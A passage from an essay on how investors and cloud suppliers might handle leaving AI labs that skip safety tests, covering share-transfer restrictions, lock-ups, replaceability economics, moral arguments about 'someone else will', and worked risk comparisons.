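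A backer that contributed to the harm still owes its share of the remedy after it leaves. The Ethical Trading Initiative expects the responsibility to monitor the effects of an exit to last about six months in a typical case. It also suggests telling the former partner what would have to change for the company to return, which gives the partner a reason to improve.

A public explanation can do damage. In Russia, announcing an exit plan could have put staff at risk of arrest. For an AI backer, the more likely problem is that details of a dangerous capability would help attackers. The backer could say publicly that the lab hadn't finished its tests, and give the details only to regulators.

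Much of this is easier if the contract provides for it. A model clause from the Responsible Contracting Project, which the Ethical Trading Initiative reproduces, requires the side that ends a contract to consider the harm, work with the other side to reduce it, and give reasonable notice. A similar clause would suit a compute contract if it also allowed immediate suspension in an emergency.

### A fund with a small stake

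Suppose a fund owns 0.1% of a listed lab whose founders control the vote. The lab has released two models before finishing the tests that its own policy requires, but nobody has been hurt yet. The fund didn't encourage the early releases, so it is at most directly linked to the risk.

The fund has almost no leverage, but it can try to gain some by writing jointly with other holders or approaching the lab's independent directors. Since a skipped test could lead to severe harm, the fund shouldn't wait the year and a half that successful engagements often take. It should set a much shorter limit, perhaps six months, with an earlier review if the lab announces another large release.

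The relationship isn't crucial, because the fund can buy plenty of other shares. Leaving would hurt hardly anyone, so a brief assessment is enough. The Ethical Trading Initiative accepts a brief assessment when a small buyer leaves a supplier with many other customers. The fund can't vet who buys its shares on a stock exchange, but how it handles confidential information and explains the sale publicly still matters. If the lab hasn't changed after six months, the fund should probably sell and explain why.

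An index fund is different because it has to hold whatever is in its index. The OECD's advice for companies that can't leave fits quite well, so the fund should monitor the lab, vote where it can, and explain its position. The fund's manager can also offer clients a version without the lab.

A fund that is only allowed to sell has little leverage, and the test doesn't give it more. Selling would mainly end the fund's connection to the lab and would change little about what the lab does. Ending that connection is a legitimate reason for the fund's clients to want a sale, but the fund shouldn't claim that the sale made the lab safer.

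### A cloud company that depends on a lab

Suppose a cloud company earns $1 billion a month, $400 million of it from the same lab. It has considerable leverage because the lab would need months to move its models elsewhere. If the company knows about the skipped tests and still delivers new machines for training the next model, it may already be contributing to the harm. It would then have to stop contributing, for example by withholding those machines until the lab finishes the tests, even if it kept serving the lab's existing customers.

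Whether the supplier could call the relationship crucial depends partly on the market. While compute is scarce, it might rent the lab's machines to someone else within three months, so leaving would cost it at most $1.2 billion in lost revenue. That would hurt, but the supplier would have a reasonable alternative. If compute became plentiful and the machines sat idle for two years, it could lose $9.6 billion. On the broader reading, the relationship might then be crucial, even though the lab's conduct had not changed.

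Leaving could also harm other people. Hospitals and banks may have built services on the lab's models, and an overnight cut-off would affect them before it affected the lab's shareholders. This is a strong reason to phase out the service gradually, but a weak one to keep supplying machines for training new models, on which no hospital yet depends. The company can therefore treat them differently:

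- Training of new models stops at the first missed deadline.
- Capacity for existing customers continues on a schedule that gives them time to move.
- The contract ends at the next lawful opportunity if the lab still refuses to finish its tests.

The cloud company's own loss of revenue shouldn't count as a harm of leaving. The commentary concerns harm to people, although layoffs at the company could count. The company should also start reducing its dependence on the lab long before a dispute, for example by selling new capacity to other customers. If it cut the lab's share of its revenue from 40% to 15%, it could make a much more believable threat to leave.

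### Catastrophic but uncertain harm

Human rights standards mostly developed around harms that were already visible, such as child labour in a factory. The worst harms people fear from AI haven't happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are.

The standards differ on how to treat a risk's likelihood. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* states that a low probability doesn't offset high severity, and that a company can't simply weigh its own cost of preventing harm against its cost of being responsible for it. The OECD ranks risks by both severity and likelihood. Under either approach, a serious possibility of catastrophe deserves urgent attention, but a backer can act urgently without leaving.

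Suppose a backer believes that a lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next two years. If the backer stays, it has a 10% chance of persuading the lab to adopt a reform that would halve the risk, so the expected risk is 0.95%. If it leaves, the lab slows down slightly and the risk falls to 0.98%, so staying is better. If the catastrophe would kill 1 million people, staying saves an expected 300 more lives than leaving, and if it would kill 100 million, staying saves 30,000 more. Greater severity makes the choice matter more, but doesn't change which option is better.

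Evidence about the backer's influence can change the answer. In this example, staying is better only if the chance of persuading the lab is above 4%. If the lab ignores a first deadline and the backer's estimate falls from 10% to 2%, the expected risk of staying rises to 0.99%, and the backer should leave. Leaving would also be better from the start if the backer's money or machines were speeding up the dangerous work and withdrawing them would cut the risk to 0.8%. Whether withdrawal would cut the risk that much depends heavily on whether someone else would replace them.

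Severity matters when the backer weighs a reduction in risk against other consequences. A cloud company might reasonably accept a small chance of a minor harm to avoid disrupting thousands of businesses. It shouldn't accept a similar chance of millions of deaths to avoid the same disruption. Severity is also a reason to set short deadlines, because an accident could happen while the backer waits, and no later remedy would undo it.

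Because the danger may turn out to be exaggerated, backers have reason to prefer steps they can reverse, such as suspending a risky training run for a month. An investor that sells would also lose any information rights it could have used to learn more about the danger. If the danger looks imminent, a supplier that can stop it should suspend first and investigate afterwards.

The comparison with Russia supports quick exit only in some cases. Companies that stayed there paid taxes to a state that was already waging a war, so the harm was certain and continuing. A small shareholder in an AI lab may add nothing to the risk. A supplier whose machines train a model it fears is much closer to the Russian case, even though the harm is uncertain.

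The argument for staying is weakest where it relies on the backer's estimate of its own influence. A company that earns $400 million a month from a lab will easily convince itself that it has a 10% chance of changing the lab's mind. It should write down its estimate, the evidence for it and the date by which it expects a result, and ask an independent expert with no money in the lab to review them. If the lab hasn't changed its mind by that date, the expert should make the new estimate.

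## Selling shares in a private AI lab

An investor that decides to leave a lab may not be allowed to sell its shares. Anyone can sell shares in a listed company within seconds, and the company has no say in who buys them. A private company's bylaws and investment contracts normally let it block a sale, with no exception for holders who are leaving over safety.

Among the largest labs, these rules now matter most at OpenAI, which is still private. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has been publicly traded since 2004. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but hadn't decided on the timing, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company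 advantages* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

### Consent and the right of first refusal

Under a consent rule, a holder needs the company's approval before selling. OpenAI (2025) warned in July 2025 that nobody can transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent. Pledging the shares as security for a loan also counts as a transfer. Anthropic (2026) had a similar rule while it was private. A sale without its board's approval was void, so the buyer could pay in full and still have no rights as a shareholder.

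A right of first refusal lets the company, or sometimes its other investors, buy shares that a holder has agreed to sell to someone else, on the same terms. If a fund agrees to sell its stake in a lab to a pension fund for $100 million, the lab might have 30 days to buy the shares itself at that price. The seller gets its money either way, but it can't be sure that the buyer it vetted will end up with the shares. Outside buyers may also hesitate to spend months studying a deal that someone else can take from them.

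A right of first refusal is much easier on the seller than a consent rule alone, because the lab has to buy the shares to stop the sale instead of simply refusing permission.

Labs have good reason to want these powers, because they don't want a competitor or a hostile government to buy in, particularly if shareholders receive confidential information. But the consent rule also gives the lab leverage over the investor. A fund that hopes to sell next year has a reason not to criticise the lab this year, even if nobody at the lab has threatened to refuse consent.

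### Company-run sales

Private companies sometimes organise share sales, often called tender offers, in which the company decides who may sell, how much, at what price and to whom. If a lab held one sale a year and let each holder sell a fifth of its original stake, a holder would need five sales to sell everything.

In February 2026 Anthropic offered current and former employees the chance to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Gülen's *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (2026). Outside investors weren't eligible to sell. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO* reports that employees kept so many of their shares that buyers couldn't get all they wanted. A venture fund that wanted to leave Anthropic that spring would therefore probably have found buyers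 easily, but it needed permission to sell.

### Vehicles for small investors and unauthorised sales

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company set up to hold a single asset. Suppose 500 people each put $10,000 into an SPV that buys $5 million of a lab's shares. The SPV becomes the lab's one new shareholder, while the 500 people own shares in the SPV and usually pay fees to whoever runs it. An investor could try to get around a consent rule by moving its shares into an SPV and then selling the SPV.

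Anthropic barred SPVs from owning its stock and said any transfer to one was void. OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives, says finance and legal staff dislike SPVs because they complicate compliance and shareholder records.

OpenAI's warning covers indirect sales through SPVs, forward contracts and digital tokens. In a forward contract, a holder takes money now and promises to hand over the shares later, for example after a listing. A token represents a claim on shares. OpenAI says that these indirect sales may invalidate the underlying shares, and that it won't recognise a sale that breaks its rules. It acknowledges that not every offer of its equity is a problem.

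Anthropic went further in May 2026 and named eight trading platforms, including Forge and Hiive. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) points out that many people, and perhaps some institutions, may believe they own Anthropic shares when they don't. Forge replied that it never moves a private company's shares without approval, and Hiive also defended its transfers, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic has since cut the list on its website to one firm, but cautions that it hasn't necessarily approved the firms it removed.

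An investor leaving over safety should avoid these methods, because the buyer could lose everything and the investor would remain the lab's registered shareholder. A pension fund that invested through an ordinary venture fund has a better option. It can sell its interest in the venture fund, usually with the manager's consent, while the venture fund keeps its shares in the lab. OpenAI's ban on indirect transfers might still apply if the venture fund owned little besides OpenAI shares.

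### The FTX sale

The best-known sale of a large stake in a private lab was involuntary. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million in 2021, according to Unchained, and went bankrupt in November 2022. The managers of its estate had to sell its assets at a good price to repay customers and other creditors, and weren't leaving over anything Anthropic had done.

The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reports that in March 2024 the estate agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of its stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million. FTX had paid about $333 million for those shares. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment of Abu Dhabi, paid $500 million for 16.6 million shares. BTW Media's *FTX to sell majority of stake in Anthropic for US$884 million* links ATIC to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the United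 Arab Emirates (UAE). Jane Street, a trading firm, paid $100 million for 3.3 million shares. The other 22 buyers, who included the Ford Foundation, the venture firm HOF Capital and funds managed by Fidelity, paid about $284 million in total. All the buyers seem to have paid about $30 a share. The estate sold the rest of its stake later that year.

Several sovereign wealth funds wanted to buy FTX's stake in Anthropic. CNBC reported that national security concerns kept Saudi Arabia out, according to CryptoNewz's *FTX Strikes Deal to Offload Two-Thirds of Anthropic Stake for $884M*. CNBC's sources also said that the shares had no voting rights and that Anthropic's founders could challenge any buyer, although the founders took no part in the talks.

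If that account is right, a private lab can keep out a buyer it distrusts even in a bankruptcy, where the seller needs the money and a court can sometimes override restrictions on transfers. A Saudi fund wouldn't have had any votes, so the concern can't have been about voting. Excluding a rich bidder may also have lowered the price, leaving less money for FTX's creditors.

The screening had limits, though. More than half of the shares went to a company tied to another Gulf state. OnlyCFO also notes that many SPVs apparently bought Anthropic stock through the bankruptcy, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later position that SPVs can't own any of its stock.

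### Anthropic and Gulf investors

Anthropic's attitude to Gulf money changed when it wanted the money itself. In July 2025 Wired reported on a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't happy about it, but argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without capital from the region. In September Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation from investors including Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

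The change was smaller than it sounds. A company linked to the UAE had already bought more Anthropic stock than anyone else in the FTX sale, and the country reportedly excluded from that sale was Saudi Arabia, not the UAE or Qatar. But the buyers' money in 2024 went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic lost no funding by turning away a Saudi fund, whereas refusing investors in 2025 would have meant giving up their money.

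The lab may therefore approve a buyer that the seller would avoid, so an investor that cares who gets its shares still has to vet the buyer itself. The lab may also block a buyer that the investor would accept.

### Lock-ups after a listing

A stock-market listing doesn't free existing shareholders to sell immediately. In a lock-up, they promise the banks running the offering that they won't sell for a set period, because selling many shares at once could push down the price. Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, a law firm's model text for prospectuses, uses a period of 180 days. Its lock-up covers directors, executives and the holders of nearly all the stock, though the banks can agree to an earlier sale.

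Before its listing, Anthropic considered a lock-up longer than 180 days, and also whether to let existing shareholders sell in the offering itself, which SpaceX hadn't done, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic's October filing allowed for such sales. An amendment of 10 November gave the earliest dates on which others could sell, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes the schedule from the final prospectus:

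| Date | Shares that holders can sell for the first time |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff and by directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
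| Over the following year | The rest, in batches about two weeks apart after each set of results |

Lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that could come from options and convertible loans. Holders will be free to sell only about a fifth of that total once the batch due after the annual results is released.

Employees got the earliest chance to sell, with 10% of their shares eligible on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. A venture fund that decided in September 2026 to leave Anthropic over safety would have needed the board's consent to sell before the listing. Unless it was included among the sellers in the offering, it couldn't start selling on the exchange until at least 15 December, and it might need much of 2027 to finish.

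The price can move a lot in the meantime. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $88.30 the next day. A fund with a million locked-up shares could not sell while their value fell by $23 million.

### Partial exits

A holder that can't sell its shares can still reduce its involvement with the lab in some ways, but only declining to buy shares in a new funding round directly reduces the money the lab can raise. Declining also shrinks the holder's percentage stake. If a lab issues new shares equal to 10% of the existing ones, a holder that owned 1% and buys none ends up with about 0.91%.

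Declining to invest works best when the lab is short of other investors, and OpenAI has moved closer to that position. In September 2026 it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December it had cut this target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected. A large investor that declined now and cited safety concerns would have more influence than it would have had a year earlier. An investor that has already promised to buy, as Amazon has, can decline only if its contract allows it.

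A holder who sells shares in a company-run sale reduces its stake and future profit but doesn't take money away from the lab. The lab chooses the buyers, and only holders it invites can sell.

Giving away the proceeds means the holder no longer profits from conduct it objects to, and the money can do some good, such as paying for independent safety research, though the donation changes nothing at the lab. An individual or a foundation can do this freely, but a fund manager needs its clients' agreement because the money is theirs.

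Giving away the shares themselves is harder, because a gift is a transfer and would need a private lab's consent. It can also increase management's power. Amodei, for example, votes the Anthropic shares that two charities own. A donor that wants a charity to vote independently should check for such an arrangement first. It may be simpler to keep the shares, promise the money publicly and pay when a sale is possible.

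An investor can explain its position publicly without the lab's consent, unless it has signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids this. This is the only partial exit that gives other investors useful information. Speaking publicly may make the lab less willing to approve a later sale. An investor that expects to be unable to sell for years has less to lose, because the lab might never have approved a sale anyway.

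None of these steps ends the investor's connection to the lab, so it still has the duties of a company that stays.

### Whether a listing helps

A listing helps an investor that wants to leave, because once the lock-up ends the investor can sell without anyone's permission. It can therefore criticise the lab first and sell afterwards.

Once its shares trade publicly, however, the lab loses control over who buys them. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Index funds and retirement plans could soon own the shares too, so many people would become part-owners of Anthropic without deciding to (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). A Saudi fund can now buy shares on Nasdaq. The US government can review foreign purchases that bring control or access to sensitive technology,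 but normally not small passive stakes.

A seller can't vet buyers on an exchange, though very large holders are a partial exception. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and would push down the price if it sold everything on the exchange, so it would probably sell large blocks to a few institutions through a bank. It could ask who the buyers were, but they could resell the next day. Amazon's Class N shares have no votes, but they generally convert to voting Class A shares when an unrelated buyer gets them, so a sale could give the buyers votes that Amazon never had.

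Losing control over who buys shares probably does little harm at Anthropic, because the founders' majority limits what new shareholders can do with their votes. It would be much more dangerous at a lab where ordinary shareholders chose the board. A listing generally makes it easier for investors to leave a founder-controlled lab but does little to change who runs it.

Investors that keep their shares may end up knowing less about safety after a lab goes public. A listed company has to publish regular accounts and disclose its main risks, but investors' private information rights usually end when it lists. Any OpenAI investors with a right to ask about safety tests should use it before the first half of 2027.

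## Whether leaving lowers risk if someone else steps in

An investor that sells its shares in a lab stops profiting from the lab's conduct, but the buyer takes its place. Others can also step in when a fund turns down a funding round or a cloud company ends a contract. Leaving makes the public safer only if the lab ends up with fewer resources or more careful backers, and it could make the public less safe.

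Some people have invested in AI labs for this reason. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, bought into Anthropic and DeepMind because he saw AI as a threat. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. A backer that stays in a lab for the sake of safety relies on four premises:

- Another backer would supply the same money or compute.
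- That backer would be less careful.
- A backer that stays has influence over the lab and will use it.
- Staying doesn't itself add to the risk.

If the only true premise is that someone else would step in, leaving neither helps nor harms. The case for staying also requires that the successor would be worse or that the current investor or supplier has some real influence over the lab.

### Whether someone else would step in

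When an investor sells existing shares, someone else buys them and the lab's cash does not change, so the sale can affect the lab only through the share price.

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) contains the first formal model of this effect. Suppose 100 equally rich investors own a polluting company and ten of them sell. Each of the other 90 has to hold about 11% more shares, and they will only do that at a lower price because it ties more of their wealth to the company. The lower price raises the company's cost of capital, meaning the return it must offer to attract new money. If cleaning up costs less than the company would gain by winning the ten investors back, it cleans up. In the model, with realistic numbers, more than 20% of investors would have to shun polluters before any polluter reformed. At the time, green investors held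 at most 10% of funds.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, find a much smaller effect. Their formula uses the share of money that belongs to socially conscious investors, the share of companies those investors avoid, and how closely the returns of avoided companies follow the rest of the market. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The avoided companies' returns are very similar to those of other companies, so other investors need little extra return to swap one for the other. Divestment therefore raises the avoided companies' cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company planning a $10 billion investment would need to earn an extra $440,000 a year from it, which wouldn't change many decisions.

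Berk and van Binsbergen found that adding a company to the index tracked by the world's largest social index fund, or removing it, had little effect on its share price. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites an older study that found that divestment from South Africa under apartheid had no effect on the share prices of South African companies.

Berk and van Binsbergen think socially responsible investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect, four times the figure in the 2001 model. A few funds selling Anthropic's shares would fall far short of either threshold.

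Refusing to buy new shares is different, because the lab goes without the money until someone else provides it. Berk and van Binsbergen expect this to achieve little when a project is profitable, since plenty of other investors will fund it. That is convincing for a company that needs $50 million, but less so for a lab that wants $20 billion, because few investors can provide a billion or more. If a fund withdrew $2 billion from a $20 billion round and other investors replaced $1.5 billion of it, the round would shrink by 2.5%.

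Compute is the hardest of the three to replace quickly while chips are scarce. But a cloud company that takes machines away from one lab will usually rent them to someone else, often a rival lab, in which case the total compute available for AI stays the same. Suppose losing the machines removes 8 units of risk at the first lab and gaining them adds 5 at the rival. Total risk then falls by 3. If the rival is reckless and adds 9 units instead, total risk rises by 1, even though nobody replaced the cloud company at the first lab. A supplier that leaves over safety should therefore care as much about its next customer as a seller of shares cares about the buyer. Renting the machines to weather forecasters or hospitals would avoid the problem, though they may pay less.

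### Whether the next backer would be less careful

Investors who sell shares out of social concern probably care more than the people who buy from them, as Berk and van Binsbergen point out. If the buyers shared the concern, they wouldn't want the shares.

In the early 2000s, Talisman, a Canadian oil company, owned part of an oil project in Sudan whose revenue helped the government fight a civil war. Talisman sold its stake under pressure from human rights campaigners, and India's state oil company ONGC bought it. The project continued, and the campaigners had far less influence over ONGC than they'd had over Talisman. Telenor, a Norwegian phone company, later had a similar problem when it left Myanmar.

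However, a backer that uses this argument will tend to judge its own character generously. If a fund has owned a lab's shares for five years without asking about safety, the lab faces no less scrutiny when an equally silent fund takes over. Buyers also vary. Those who bought FTX's Anthropic shares included the Ford Foundation and an Abu Dhabi company.

A successor's level of care matters only if the successor can affect the lab. A careless buyer of shares does little damage at a founder-controlled lab, but a careless supplier could host a dangerous experiment without isolating the machines. Suppliers therefore have more reason than small shareholders to worry about who replaces them.

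### Whether a backer that stays will use its influence

The best-known theoretical case for staying comes from Broccardo and colleagues. In their model, each company can pay to stop polluting, and shareholders care somewhat about other people's welfare. Suppose a company does $100 million of harm and could stop for $60 million. A shareholder who owns a hundred-thousandth of it would lose $600 if it stopped, while society would gain $40 million. If she values a dollar gained by others at only a tenth of a cent, that gain is worth $40,000 to her, so she votes to stop the pollution. When most shareholders care about others even this much, voting in the model produces the best outcome for society.

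Divestment does worse in the same model. Selfish investors buy much of what responsible ones sell, which limits the fall in price. If the most responsible investors aren't willing to bear most of the cleanup cost, nobody divests and no company changes. Divestment can even do harm by pushing companies into a cleanup that costs more than the pollution damage it prevents.

The conclusion changes if most shareholders are purely selfish. They will vote against any cleanup, so leaving is more effective than staying to vote, though neither generally reaches the best outcome.

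The model is a poor fit for AI labs. It gives shareholders a binding vote, but Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that engagement may not be feasible when a company is private or one person holds most of the votes. OpenAI is private, and Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how much harm a company does. Anthropic's founders say they care about the public, and their main disagreement with critics is about how dangerous its AI models are, which giving more weight to other people's welfare wouldn't settle.

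Some evidence suggests that owners can influence companies without using their votes. *Divestment and Engagement* (2024) classified public pension funds as green or not by the political party that controlled them, and used shifts in state politics to separate the effect of ownership from the funds' choice of companies. Companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions when green funds owned more of their shares, while emissions stayed the same or rose when other funds owned more. *Influence without Activism*, a later version of the study, found no sign that green owners filed more proposals or voted against more directors. Managers may simply have tried to please their shareholders.

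Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that socially responsible investment funds chose companies with less pollution and safer workplaces but didn't significantly change how those companies behaved. The funds also rarely filed shareholder proposals. The economists call this "impact washing". Their result conflicts with the one for a state's pension fund, perhaps because managers pay more attention to that kind of investor than to a fund that picks companies which already behave well. Neither study covers a company whose founders control the votes.

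A backer can test whether it has influence over a lab by looking at its own record. If it can't name any request it made to the lab last year, it shouldn't count on having influence later. Tallinn, who invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, now says his plan failed. He complains of "a dissonance between privately being concerned" and publicly avoiding any step that would help. His is only one case, but he had more money and more interest in safety than most investors.

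### Rewarding a lab that changes

An investor can also leave and promise to return if the company reforms. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) compares excluding all polluters with investing only in those that reform. Exclusion denies a polluter capital but gives it no reason to improve, because investors will avoid it whatever it does. Similarly, if a fund rules out all AI labs, a lab that lets outsiders test its models gets no more money from it than one that refuses.

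Conditional investment also has a drawback, because the money helps the company grow. Suppose a lab's reforms cut the risk from each unit of its activity by 10%, but the new money lets it do 20% more. Its total risk then rises by 8%, so the investment has made the world more dangerous despite the reforms.

Like a threat to leave, a promise to return must be believable. If the investor's return is worth $400 million to a lab and the reform costs $300 million, the lab won't reform when it sees only a 50% chance that the investor will come back, because its expected gain is $200 million. Edmans and colleagues conclude that reform happens only when the investor's social concern is moderate, since an investor with little concern buys anyway and one with a great deal stays away even after signs of reform. Better disclosure can also discourage reform, because the share price then reflects its cost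 more fully.

*Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) similarly concludes that shifting a portfolio towards better companies can help if it rewards companies for how much they improve. An investor who leaves a lab could write down the exact change that would bring them back and, ideally, sign a commitment to invest once an auditor confirms it.

### Whether backing a lab adds to the risk

An investor that keeps shares it already owns adds very little to the risk, because the lab already has the money. A fund that buys newly issued shares, or a supplier that delivers new machines, adds to the risk unless another backer would have supplied just as much on the same terms.

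Whoever steps in often does so on different terms. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, points out that an additional arms seller can push prices down, so that an oppressive government ends up with more weapons. Compute could work the same way. A lab with $10 billion to spend could buy one gigawatt at $10 billion per gigawatt. If one supplier withdrew and the price rose by 10%, the lab could buy only about 0.91 gigawatts, or 9% less, even if other suppliers replaced the one that left.

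A backer can add to the risk in other ways, for example by lobbying against regulation on the lab's behalf. The backer's name may also reassure investors who would otherwise have looked more closely at the lab.

However, a lab with less money would not necessarily be safer. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) found that heavy polluters polluted more when their cost of capital rose, while companies that were already clean barely changed when theirs fell. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, a rise of one percentage point in a heavy polluter's cost of capital goes with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales.

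By analogy, a lab that is short of money might cut its safety tests, which bring in no immediate revenue. If the 6.2-tonne effect scales linearly, Berk and van Binsbergen's 0.44 basis points would add only about 0.03 tonnes per million dollars of sales. So at the current scale of divestment, selling shares does very little good and, by this route, very little harm.

The comparison is limited because the 6.2 tonnes measure emissions per dollar of sales, and a company's total emissions could still fall if it sold less. An AI lab's most dangerous work is also very expensive. Suppose a lab plans to spend $15 billion on training a new model and $1 billion on safety. If it comes up $500 million short, it may cut its safety budget. If it comes up $10 billion short, it can't train the model as planned. Refusing to fund the lab could therefore do more harm than good if the backer is small, but more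 good than harm if the backer is very large.

### The moral argument about "someone else will"

A backer might accept that its money or machines do harm and still say that leaving would change nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else will if he doesn't. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover observes that the excuse would also cover a hired killer, since someone will always take the work. The excuse is still hard to answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, because the consequences seem the same either way.

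Glover separates actions that make no difference from those that make a difference too small to notice. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal a villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of 100 plates. No villager can notice one missing bean, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a fund that supplies 1% of a lab's money is responsible for some of the harm. The reasoning doesn't apply if another fund was waiting to take its place, because then the lab would have had the full amount anyway.

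Glover considers the side effects of taking or refusing the weapons job. A scientist who refuses can do something useful instead, and his refusal on principle may influence colleagues in a way that taking the job could not. He can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and secretly works slowly, he must constantly deceive people, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Many of these points also apply to backers. An investor that leaves can spend the money on something else, and one that stays may get used to defending the lab in public. Berk and van Binsbergen add that responsible investors achieve most when they fund projects that nobody would fund for profit, such as independent tests of AI models.

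Refusals can also build on each other, which Glover calls a spiral. When people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence and stop buying too. One bank's refusal to lend to a lab may change nothing, but a third refusal could make other banks reconsider. Nobody can predict where a spiral will start, but a backer, especially a well-known one, shouldn't put the chance at zero. Broccardo and colleagues think exit spreads news better than voting does, since each famous name that joins a campaign is a new story. They warn that a campaign's success in getting attention doesn't necessarily reflect the merit of its cause.

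Glover accepts that the excuse "someone else will do it anyway" sometimes holds despite side effects. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. Few backers of AI labs are in that position.

Other philosophers think that a person's own part in a harm matters even if someone else would have caused it anyway. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Bernard Williams defended a related idea of integrity with the example of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams thought it wasn't obvious that the traveller should shoot. Glover replies that by refusing, the traveller would keep his own hands clean but let other people die. Glover would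 admire the character of someone who couldn't bring himself to shoot, but would still think the decision wrong.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large AI models, agrees with Williams. It concludes that comparing the harm of two models leaves out whether we are the ones who build the bad one. It also treats the choice not to build as a collective decision that depends on professional norms. This second point is more practical, because replacement depends on others being willing to step in, and norms can make them less willing. One backer leaving on its own might change nothing, but an industry agreement not to fund untested models would change a lot, subject to competition law.

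Christensen objects that someone who makes money using the excuse that others would do it anyway is exploiting the victims. He contrasts arms sellers with funeral directors, who also profit from other people's misfortune but do so by easing it. This objection is much stronger against a backer that stays for the profit than against one that stays to reduce harm. A backer could ask whether it would still stay if it had to give away everything it earned from the lab. If not, safety isn't its real reason for staying.

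Christensen also considers what a seller knew at the time. In 2014, after Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on protesters, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, argued that the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen thinks that even if this was true, an official who approved the sale without checking would have acted wrongly, because the stakes were high and the assumption needed evidence. Likewise, a cloud company that claims its rivals would have served a lab should be able to show that, before signing, it asked whether they had machines available.

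Some defenders of the argument go further than Hammond did. British politicians have defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia on grounds that would make the sales permissible and even praiseworthy. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* evaluates this claim. Tallinn gives the same kind of reason for investing. MacAskill (2014) is more cautious when he applies replaceability to morally controversial careers. He considers only what a person has most altruistic reason to do, and leaves open what they are obliged to do.

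### A worked comparison

A backer can put the parts of the argument together in one inequality. Let *r* be the chance that someone replaces it. Let *g* be the risk that its departure removes if nobody does, after subtracting any risk added when rival labs gain. Let *d* be the risk that a less careful replacement adds. Let *p* be the chance that staying wins a safety measure, and *x* the risk that the measure removes. Leaving lowers risk more than staying if

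(1 − *r*) × *g* − *r* × *d* > *p* × *x*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lab's present risk is 100 units, *g* is 5, *d* is 1, *p* is 0.05 and *x* is 10. Staying then removes an expected 0.5 units of risk.

| Chance of replacement | Expected risk removed by leaving | Expected risk removed by staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.4 (the risk rises) | 0.5 | Staying |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
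| 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.5 | Leaving |

The result depends heavily on how much influence the backer thinks it has. Leaving is better when the chance of replacement is below about 83% if *p* is zero, but only below about 53% if *p* is 0.18. A backer that overestimates its influence will therefore stay in many cases where it should leave. If the backer expects its replacement to be just as careful, so that *d* is zero, staying and leaving are equally good at a 90% chance of replacement.

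The inequality leaves out what the backer does with its money after leaving. If it pays for independent testing that removes 1 unit of risk, and the chance of replacement is 90%, leaving would remove 0.6 units on balance and be slightly better than staying.

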